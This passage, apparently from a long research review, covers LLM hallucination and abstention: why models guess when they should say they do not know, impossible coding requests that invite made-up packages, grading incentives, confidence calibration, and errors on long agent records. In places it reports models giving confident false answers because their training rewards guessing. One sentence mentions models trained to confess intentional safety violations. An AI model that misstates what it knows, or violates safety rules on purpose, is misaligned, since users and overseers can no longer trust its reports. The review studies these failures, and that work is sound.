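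| Questions | Right | Wrong | Refused | Overall false-answer rate | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 89 | 54 | 0 | 38% | 100% |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 102 | 0 | 67% | 100% |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 246 | 147 | 50% | 63% |

The overall rate again peaks in the middle, but dates probably explain this better than familiarity does. Nearly every question about later events mentions a year, and nearly all refusals begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The model never refused a question about an earlier event, however obscure.

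Llama 3.2 3B, another of the three models, got about the same share of all questions right as Qwen3-1.7B, but it refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it couldn't answer, compared with 37% for Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei concludes that post-training probably determines whether a model answers or refuses by default. Llama 3's post-training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, and the published reports on the Qwen and Gemma models describe no such stage.

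Kazei also altered Qwen3-1.7B's internal activity just before its first word. Pushing it strongly away from refusal turned 77% of 30 refusals into false answers, so the model had mostly not been withholding answers it knew. Pushing it toward refusal made nearly all of 30 wrong answers open like refusals, but only 30% ended as refusals. In the rest, the model went on to give an answer.

These experiments cover small open-weight models and one Claude model from 2024. Current frontier models may work differently.

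### Code that cannot exist

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that no code can satisfy and 91 similar ones that have a solution. The requests come with no tests to exploit, unlike the impossible coding tasks that researchers use to study cheating. A language model graded the responses, and its verdicts matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

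The models responded to 54% of the impossible requests with code that had no basis in any real package, theorem or specification. They refused 31% and gave a sound answer to the remaining 15%, for example by correcting a misspelled name. Only one of 1,547 responses to solvable requests wrongly refused, so general caution does not explain the refusals of impossible ones.

The requests fall into three families:

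- Theoretical impossibilities break a theorem or contradict themselves. One asks for an exact count of the distinct items in a stream, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are.
- Plausible nonexistent entities are packages, language features and other components that nobody has published. One request involves express-fastrouter, supposedly a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript.
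- A smaller mixed family includes misspelled package names, libraries requested in the wrong language and altered versions of textbook problems.

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent entities | npm packages and Rust crates only | Mixed family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% | 34% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% | 10% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% | 13% |

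Across the 17 models that Dasu and colleagues tested, larger models hallucinated much less on theoretical impossibilities. They improved less on nonexistent entities, where the trend with size was too weak to rule out chance. The clearest comparison is between two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss that differ mainly in size. The 20-billion-parameter version hallucinated on 30% of theoretical impossibilities and 79% of nonexistent entities, compared with 26% and 80% for the 120-billion-parameter version. Size may not account for the whole difference between larger and smaller models, because Dasu and colleagues ran models with up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form and the larger ones at full precision.

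When a request mentioned dotenv-vault-lite, a package that does not exist, the largest model in the study (DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters) supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. In response to the same request, 16 of the 17 models treated the package as real. Such answers can be dangerous because an attacker can register the made-up name and wait for developers to install the package.

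Hallucination rates also varied with the wording of the request. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests that asked for an example for internal documentation, but on 43% of those from someone who said they were learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of this gap may come from differences between the requests. The wordings kept the same order, however, after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request.

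About two-thirds of the hallucinated responses contained no warning. Another 19% included a warning that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but still provided the code. Dasu and colleagues call this hedged compliance and count it as hallucination, though a definition limited to false statements presented as true would exclude some of these cases.

Models that hallucinated less tended to hedge more often when they did hallucinate. Hedged compliance made up 29% of hallucinations for the three models with the lowest rates, but 4% for the two oldest models. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to detect a problem before they learn to act on it. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation between hedging and hallucination across all 17 models was −0.46 (p = 0.06), and the grader matched human labels for this kind of behaviour only 67% of the time.

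### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies seem to disagree about how models respond when asked about things that don't exist. In HalluHard's short test, models tended to abstain on invented paintings and papers, but in the coding study, models fabricated answers to 94% of requests for nonexistent npm packages. The choice of models may explain some of the difference, since Dasu and colleagues tested only open-weight ones.

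The names may matter more. Express and dotenv are real and widely used, so express-fastrouter and dotenv-vault-lite combine familiar parts in an ordinary way. If those parts are enough to trigger recognition, the half-known account predicts that models will invent details about a package because its name looks familiar, even though the package doesn't exist.

Rates for nonexistent components also varied widely between programming ecosystems: 94% for npm packages, 87% for Rust crates, 63% for Python modules and 33% for Java. Familiar-looking names might explain part of this variation, but this is conjecture because Dasu and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activity.

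The coding requests also test whether a model will challenge a user. Someone who asks which gallery represents an artist may accept "I don't know", but a request to use a package implies that the package exists, so the model has to contradict the user to refuse. The lower rates for requests worded as questions fit this explanation, as does hedged compliance, in which the model states the problem and proceeds anyway. Better recognition of unknown names would not fix hedged compliance, because the model has already identified the problem.

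Theoretical impossibilities require a different skill, because to refuse one, a model usually has to know a theorem or notice a contradiction. Larger models are more likely to do this, so results for this family are weak evidence about half-known facts. The boundary between the families is unclear, though, because this one also includes invented algorithms such as "Zeta-Gradient BFS", which seem closer to the nonexistent packages.

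Neither study measures enough levels of familiarity to trace a full curve. A direct test would use facts ranging from very common to absent in the training text, give the invented items equally ordinary names, and record both rates at each level.

### Repetition, broken text and hallucination

Older models often failed in more visible ways when they were uncertain. *From Loops to Oops* (Maor Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) studied three behaviours that models fall back on when uncertain: repeating the same text, producing degenerate text, and hallucinating. It compared models from the same families that differed in size, amount of training text, or whether they had learned to follow instructions. As models became more advanced, their fallback shifted from repetition to degenerate text and then to hallucination. Within a single output, even the best models moved through these behaviours in the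 opposite order as uncertainty grew, from hallucination to degenerate text and finally to repetition.

No one seems to have repeated this experiment directly on current models. In the coding study, fewer than 2% of hallucinated responses were skeletons, repeated text or missing answers, which is consistent with visible breakdown having become rare. But MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest hallucination rate in that study, failed in another way on 28 of 361 requests, using up its output limit on reasoning before giving an answer. With eight times the limit, it finished 23 of those requests. Its unfinished outputs were long and coherent rather than repetitive, so they don't fit any of the three fallbacks that Ivgi and colleagues described.

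## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

How readily a model answers when unsure depends partly on what its training and testing reward. Kalai and colleagues argue, in a 2025 preprint and a revised version in *Nature* (April 2026), that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable and that later grading teaches models to guess. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that better incentives would be enough, because a model may be unable to tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

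### From writing to judging

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting ordinary text. A model could avoid false statements by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would predict that text badly. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that predicts text well will still produce certain errors, even if its training text contains none.

The proof compares writing with judging. Divide all plausible statements on a subject into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then set a test in which half the items come from the valid training text and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. It labels an item valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

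error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two comes from errors that the model labels valid. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. Under the labelling rule, the model labels an error valid only if its probability of writing that error is above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's share of the test.

The model can also label a valid statement invalid by giving it too low a probability. A well-calibrated model gives low-probability texts about the right total probability. But valid statements below the threshold can contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, so the rest goes to errors.

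The last term, δ, measures calibration at a single point. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts whose model probability is above the threshold and the share of real text that those texts make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model that gave those texts too much or too little probability could reduce its training error by scaling all their probabilities down or up.

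A model that never makes errors must therefore have a large δ on subjects it can't learn. Such models are easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem therefore limits pretrained models, but post-training can in principle remove the errors.

### What pretraining leaves wrong

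The theorem links hallucination to the usual reasons why a classifier fails. One is that the facts follow no pattern. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples that answer a question found only once in the training text, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. Suppose there are 100 million examples, 20% of them give a birthday that appears only once, and each person has 364 possible wrong dates. A perfectly calibrated model would then have an error rate of at least 18%.

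One-offs matter because they indicate how much is missing from the training text. If many facts appear only once in a large sample, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. Alan Turing used this reasoning to estimate the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a kind not yet seen. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely support the predicted link between one-offs, calibration and hallucination.

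Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, since the theorem already allows for such answers. The proof also describes a calibrated model, close to the minimum error rate, that abstains on new questions exactly as often as the source text would and otherwise guesses at random. Its abstentions match how often the people who wrote the text abstained, so they don't indicate what the model itself knows. As facts get rarer, the model lacks more answers and gives more false ones, but the theorem does not imply that it becomes more likely to invent an answer when it lacks one.

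A second reason is that the model is too weak to represent a pattern. Language models in the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" comes too early in the sentence. If the two endings are equally common, it gets at least half of these sentences wrong. A modern example is miscounting the letters in DEEPSEEK, which models receive as chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as single letters. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this weakness may also explain invented references. Most publications are mentioned several times online, so facts that appear only once would not alone account for so many errors.

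A third reason is that some problems are too hard to compute. If a cipher is secure, no efficient program without the key can recover a message any better than by guessing. A calibrated model trained on pairs of coded and original messages will therefore decode nearly every new message incorrectly, although "I don't know" would be a valid answer. Kalai and colleagues include this extreme case of a task beyond a model's capability to show that even a superhuman system would face the same constraint.

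### What the grading rewards

Post-training could teach a model to withhold these guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage withholding them, because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If its chance of being right is p, the expected score is

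p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the preprint misprints this as 2), so the 5% guess has an expected score of 0.05 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.8. The table gives the expected score for answering, and abstaining scores 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
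|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 | −8.50 |

On easy questions, answering scores better than abstaining in every column, so the grading scheme makes no difference. On questions the model usually fails, answering still scores better when there is no penalty, but abstaining scores better in the other columns. Grading without a penalty therefore does the most harm on these questions. For example, the difficulty curve (with a = 1) gives a success rate of 12% on questions two units beyond the capability limit. Answering 100 of them produces 88 false answers and earns 12 points without a penalty. With a penalty of 3 points per false answer, the same answers score −252.

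Abstaining always scores zero, so on average it never beats guessing, however hard the question is. The average score for a guess falls as questions get harder, but it reaches zero only when the model has no chance of being right.

This incentive would not make a model more likely to invent answers near its limit. A model fully adapted to grading without a penalty would answer every question, so its conditional hallucination rate would be 100% on easy and hard questions alike. Its overall false-answer rate would rise with difficulty only because it would get fewer questions right. If a model adapted to a penalty of 3 could judge its chances of being right, it would stop answering about 1.1 units before its limit, and its overall false-answer rate would never exceed 25%.

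Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by four well-known leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

This survey shows that the tests reward guessing, but not that models guess because of the tests. Developers also use private tests and user ratings, and they can train a model to abstain even if that lowers its leaderboard score. Experiments that change the reward are better evidence of what causes guessing.

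### The hallucination tax

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) studies reinforcement finetuning, which lets a model attempt problems many times and strengthens whatever earns a reward. In the standard version for mathematics, a correct final answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, as in most benchmarks.

The researchers trained four small open-weight models on competition problems and tested them on questions with no answer. They created some of these questions by asking OpenAI's o3-mini to make solvable problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary number. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Standard training reduced refusals by more than 80% in some cases. Afterwards, the models refused 0% to 16% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model and the test.

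Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" as a response to those. The table compares models after each kind of training. UMWP contains math word problems, and SelfAware contains factual questions such as where all aliens live.

| Model | UMWP refusals, standard training | UMWP refusals, with 10% unanswerable | SelfAware refusals, standard training | SelfAware refusals, with 10% unanswerable |
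|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Accuracy on solvable mathematics usually fell by 5 percentage points or less, but by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition problems. The smallest model barely learned to refuse in mathematics, so the reward was not enough on its own.

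These results show that a reward can change how often a model abstains, but they are weaker evidence about abstention near the capability limit. "I don't know" still earned nothing on solvable problems, so the reward still encouraged guessing when a problem was too hard for the model. The training taught models to detect missing information, which is a different skill from recognizing that a solvable problem is beyond their ability. All the solvable test questions were also mathematical, so the experiment didn't test whether the models began to refuse ordinary factual questions too.

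### Reasoning models before and after o3

Some reasoning models abstain more than their predecessors. In 2024, OpenAI found that its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But in 2025, the company reported that o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than o1 on PersonQA, its test of facts about people. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning increased hallucination or weakened abstention. They suggest that training for useful answers rewards a model for finishing its line of reasoning, even if it has to rationalise a wrong answer.

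GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model from later in 2025, did the opposite. For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues again compared it with o4-mini on SimpleQA, and added a condition in which the question included an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |
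| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 99% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98% |

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were almost indistinguishable. The one-sentence instruction raised GPT-5-mini's conditional rate from 25% to 98% without changing its stored knowledge. It also moved GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini on accuracy, the score that most leaderboards report.

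Later and larger reasoning models still guessed often. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four of them on SimpleQA without search tools or any mention of scoring. They also tested a simple remedy in which the model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The shares of wrong answers below are approximate because they are calculated from rounded published scores.

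| Model | Right | Wrong | Conditional rate | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Conditional rate, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 97% | 61% | 9% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 86% | 42% | 14% | 24% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 92% | 36% | 15% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 48% | 34% | 20% | 30% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which already abstained more often. It also lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

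Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend an "open rubric", which means telling the model how the test will score errors and abstentions. The model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they do. With the scoring stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. For the test without a penalty, the researchers replaced the abstention rule with one that picks the better of the two answers. They acknowledge that ordinary users rarely say how serious a mistake would be.

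### Whether models can tell what they know

Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from giving models more knowledge, rather than from making them better at recognising the limits of that knowledge. They call this second ability part of metacognition, which is the ability to be aware of one's own uncertainty and act on it.

The argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, while discrimination means that its right answers get higher confidence than its wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to withhold.

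AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the research that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. With an AUROC of 0.71, the model has to discard 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. It still loses about 28% of them at an AUROC of 0.85, and less than 5% only at 0.95 or above. They call this loss a "utility tax" and argue that developers are often unwilling to accept it.

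Yona and colleagues point to attempts to read truthfulness from a model's internal activity, which generalise poorly to new kinds of question. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess their own misbehaviour. The models learned to confess intentional safety violations but not hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model can't report an error that it doesn't represent internally. The storage theorems are consistent with this, since they imply that a model with limited memory gives some falsehoods the same confidence as facts.

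They propose letting models express doubt instead of forcing them to choose between answering and abstaining. If a model would give conflicting answers when asked the same question several times, its wording should reflect that. They would count only confident errors as hallucinations, so a wrong answer offered as a tentative guess would not qualify. Researchers differ on this. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), a review of definitions, reports that 25 of 91 papers on text models treat acknowledged uncertainty as a distinct case.

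Learning to express its own uncertainty should be easier for a model than learning to perfectly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, because it only has to match its words to its internal state, not to the outside world. But a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer will still sound sure of it. Developers also write the training examples of doubt in advance, while what the model knows changes during training, so it may learn to express doubt about facts it knows.

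### Incentives or ability

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. Yona and colleagues agree that models can abstain, but argue that abstaining enough to eliminate errors would also withhold too many correct answers. The two groups therefore disagree about how well models can distinguish the answers they know from the ones they don't.

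GPT-5-mini's results give a rough estimate of how well it can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The estimate assumes that, when told to guess, the model repeats the answers it would have given anyway and guesses on most of the remaining questions. These added guesses are then right about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the answers it gives without being told to guess. When the model can abstain, it still gives 73% of the right answers and 27% of the wrong answers that it gives when told to guess. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.73, near the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues report.

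Even this modest ability to tell right answers from wrong ones removed nearly three-quarters of GPT-5-mini's false answers. So o4-mini could probably have withheld many of its wrong guesses too, and the most likely reason it did not is that it was trained differently. The consistency check supports this view, since it reduced errors using only information that the models could already produce.

*The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (Ruscio, 2026) reports that models detect uncertainty internally but answer anyway, because pretraining rewards confident prediction and does not comparably support abstention. Connecting the uncertainty signal directly to the model's output restored refusals. If this result holds widely, models sometimes hallucinate even though they have the information they need to abstain.

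Incentives do not fully explain why models guess. Even when GPT-5-mini was free to abstain, 57% of the answers it gave were wrong. By abstaining, it had already lost just over a quarter of the answers it could have gotten right. Abstaining more often would have prevented some errors but lost many more right answers, because its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones was limited (AUROC near 0.73).

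The four larger models also answered too often when the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for errors. Without the consistency check, they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They may have misjudged their chances of being right, or training may never have taught them to account for such penalties.

It seems likely that training and grading largely determine how often a model guesses, while how well it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones determines how many right answers it must give up to guess less. Training alone gives no reason to expect a model to invent more near the limit of its capability, since a model rewarded for guessing guesses at every level of difficulty.

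Discrimination could be such a reason if it got worse as questions got harder. A model that abstained below a fixed level of confidence would then let through a larger share of its errors on hard questions. There are hints of such a decline in the studies that Yona and colleagues review. In one, GPT-4o-mini had an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies, a task that draws on rare facts. In another, the average across 30 combinations of model and task was 0.79. But the two studies used different models and methods, so the gap may have nothing to do with difficulty.

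## Harder problems and longer inputs

Models usually give more false answers as researchers raise the difficulty of a task step by step. Many of these tests record only right and wrong answers, so it is harder to tell whether models also become more willing to invent. The best evidence on this comes from older chat models and a 2026 test on long computer sessions. The older models seldom became more likely to abstain as questions got harder. In the 2026 test, the strongest model made most of its mistakes on questions about the limits of the evidence.

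### Hard questions and older chat models

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The models came from OpenAI's GPT line, Meta's LLaMA line and BLOOM, an open research project. Some were only pretrained, and others were also trained to follow instructions.

The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and reworked information such as schedules. Each question appeared in 15 wordings. The researchers scored difficulty from 0 to 100 as the percentage of people who would fail, as estimated by survey participants. Adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35, and solving the anagram "ngiotuq" (the answer is "quoting") scores 50.

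Zhou and colleagues sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but avoidance mostly did not rise to match. Avoidance correlated weakly with difficulty in a few cases, such as the last three GPT models on anagrams, cities and science. In some other cases, avoidance rose at first and then levelled off.

If abstention stays flat while accuracy falls, the conditional hallucination rate has to rise:

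conditional hallucination rate = 1 − share abstained / (1 − accuracy)

Suppose a model abstains on 5% of questions at every level of difficulty. When it gets 90% right, it gets 5% wrong, so its conditional rate is 50%. When it gets 30% right, it gets 65% wrong, so its conditional rate is 93%. A model that didn't know an answer would therefore be more likely to invent one on a hard question than on an easy one, even if it ignored difficulty when deciding whether to abstain.

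This effect must have been small in GPT-4, which almost never abstained and so had a conditional rate near 100% throughout. Zhou and colleagues calculate the conditional rate, which they call ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge). They found that it rose with the amount of computation used in training, but they don't plot it against difficulty.

Instruction training also replaced avoidance with wrong answers. The raw models were not more candid, because their avoidant answers were mostly text that did not address the question, which a user would recognise as a failure. Instruction-trained models more often gave lack of knowledge as the reason for not answering, but this increase was too small to offset the overall drop in avoidance. Ivgi and colleagues found a similar shift from obviously broken text to fluent but wrong answers.

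Fluent errors are harder to catch. In a second survey, people checking the models' outputs often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognise as hard. This mistake was rare only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check.

The models also failed on easy questions. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest difficulty level, after science scores were adjusted for lucky guesses. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. The difficulty curve therefore had a low *a*, meaning that the models made errors well below their capability limit.

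The study left out reasoning models and models that use tools. A follow-up document by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gives dozens of examples in which newer systems, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still attempted tasks beyond their ability. These examples are anecdotal, so they don't show how often this happens. The decline in abstention was reversible, since GPT-5-mini later abstained on more than half of the SimpleQA questions.

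### When confidence changes too slowly

A model can also express doubt by stating a probability that its answer is right. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. A model would show the same pattern if its confidence fell less steeply than its accuracy as questions got harder. The table uses the difficulty curve with a = 1 for accuracy and a = 0.5 for stated confidence.

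| Distance beyond the capability limit | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 88% | 73% | 15 points too low |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 2 (hard) | 12% | 27% | 15 points too high |

The model's average confidence equals its accuracy on an even mix of these questions, but the model looks badly overconfident on a test of only the hard ones. Calibration results from very hard tests therefore don't show how well a model is calibrated on ordinary questions.

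Confidence that falls more slowly than accuracy would also concentrate extra false answers just past the model's limit. Suppose the model answers whenever its confidence is above 25%. If its confidence matched its accuracy, it would stop answering about 1.1 units past its limit. Because its confidence falls more slowly, it continues to about 2.2 units, where only 10% of its answers are right. With a threshold of 75%, however, the same model would abstain on many easy questions it could have answered.

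These figures illustrate a possible mechanism and do not come from a real model. Zhou and colleagues note that training on human feedback can badly weaken calibration. They suggest that users could instead predict errors from how hard a question would be for a person, since that difficulty tracked the models' accuracy fairly well.

### Puzzles that grow until models fail

Puzzles let researchers raise difficulty without changing the rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The other three puzzles involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and taking people across a river.

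The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. They ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did at least as well as those with it. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero.

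The reasoning models also wrote longer reasoning as puzzles grew, but near the size at which accuracy collapsed, their reasoning became shorter, although most models were well below the 64,000-token cap. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On puzzles it failed, Claude often settled on a wrong solution early and spent the rest of its reasoning on it. Giving a model the algorithm in the prompt didn't help, even though it then only had to follow the steps.

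Part of the collapse could come from small errors that accumulate. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes a puzzle of *m* moves with probability *p*^*m*.

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.1% | 36% |
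| 12 | 4,095 | near zero | 2% |

A constant error rate per move can thus make accuracy fall steeply over a few added disks, but it doesn't explain all the results. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, yet went wrong before the 50th move with 12. It almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger river crossings because these are rare online. If so, unfamiliarity explains part of the apparent limit on reasoning.

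The experiment measured accuracy, and the researchers removed replies that did not follow the requested format. They would probably have removed any reply stating that the puzzle was too long to solve. The results therefore show that models fail on large puzzles, but not how often they gave such replies.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the tests did not separate reasoning from output limits, did not check that every puzzle had a solution, and used solution length to measure difficulty. One of its authors credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, but readers can check the objections themselves.

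The output limit matters only for the largest towers. If a model needs about 10 tokens to write a move and writes each move twice, once in its reasoning and once in its answer, 11 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 12 take about 82,000. The limit would prevent a complete answer for 12 disks, but models began to fail at eight, which would take about 5,000 tokens. The comment also argues that models have some awareness of their own output limits. If they stopped writing out lists of moves that they could not finish, that could explain why their reasoning got shorter. A program that checks the full list would count such a reply as a failure.

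The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct for some river crossings. The puzzle is a version of the jealous husbands problem, which has no solution for six or more couples when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three in all crossings with more than three pairs. But Claude had already failed on a solvable crossing, with three pairs and a boat for two, so unsolvable puzzles can't explain the start of the collapse.

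The third objection has the most support, including some from the original results. Claude found an 11-move river crossing harder than a 31-move Tower of Hanoi, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge this and compare sizes only within the same type of puzzle.

Newer models follow long sequences much better when they can write out their reasoning. HalluWorld, the 2026 benchmark from Liu and colleagues, includes chess questions that give the moves of a game but no board. In one set, the model must count the pieces captured over 25 to 88 moves. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

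| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 75% |

Each figure comes from about 50 games, and the models were allowed far less output without reasoning than with it. Counting captures is also a different task from planning a solution. Still, GPT-5.5 failed most games without reasoning and none with it, which suggests that a capability limit can depend heavily on whether a model can write down intermediate steps. Reasoning made little difference for GPT-5.4-mini.

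### Long computer sessions

HalluWorld also tests models on long records of real work. To produce these records, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini attempt 110 software tasks by typing commands in a Linux terminal. They chose a weak model because its sessions would be longer and messier. GPT-5.4 then wrote questions about what had happened, with answers based on the recorded state of the files. The final set has 529 questions, and a program grades the tested models' answers.

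The tested models read the record, usually 30,000 to 60,000 characters long, and answered in a fixed format. The "uncertainty" questions, about a fifth of the total, test whether a model claims more than the record supports. The memory questions are about earlier events in the session.

| Model | Wrong, all questions | Wrong, memory | Wrong, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 6% | 3% | 23% |
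| o3 | 10% | 6% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 16% | 10% | 39% |
| GLM-5 | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 34% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 57% | 49% | 73% |

About 24 of GPT-5.5's roughly 31 wrong answers were on uncertainty questions. In the simple grid worlds, it got only 0.1% of uncertainty questions wrong. A model can apparently recognise missing evidence in a simple setting but still overlook it in a long, messy record.

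Liu and colleagues describe these errors as failures to answer "cannot determine", but in both examples they print from this group, the right answer is that the record contradicts the claim. One asks whether a trained model's weights contain updates from a data file that the script had never trained on. Some of the errors are therefore misreadings of evidence in the record, so the figures only approximate how often models invent answers. If "cannot determine" were always the right answer, the conditional hallucination rate would equal the error rate, as it does for HalluHard's invented items.

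Error rates on uncertainty questions rose most with depth, the number of commands typed before the question. Rates for most other groups stayed level or rose slightly. Liu and colleagues show this in a smoothed graph but don't say how large the increase was.

Deeper sessions didn't always give the model longer inputs, however, because the researchers cut the middle out of any record over 60,000 characters. Beyond that length, a deeper session meant more missing text, and some questions may have depended on it. The result fits the idea that models claim too much when evidence is incomplete, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the cuts.

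More reasoning reduced errors overall, but had little consistent effect on uncertainty questions. The table gives accuracy, so higher is better.

| Amount of reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, all | Sonnet 4.6, uncertainty | GPT-5.5, all | GPT-5.5, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 58.7% | 86.4% | 80.8% |
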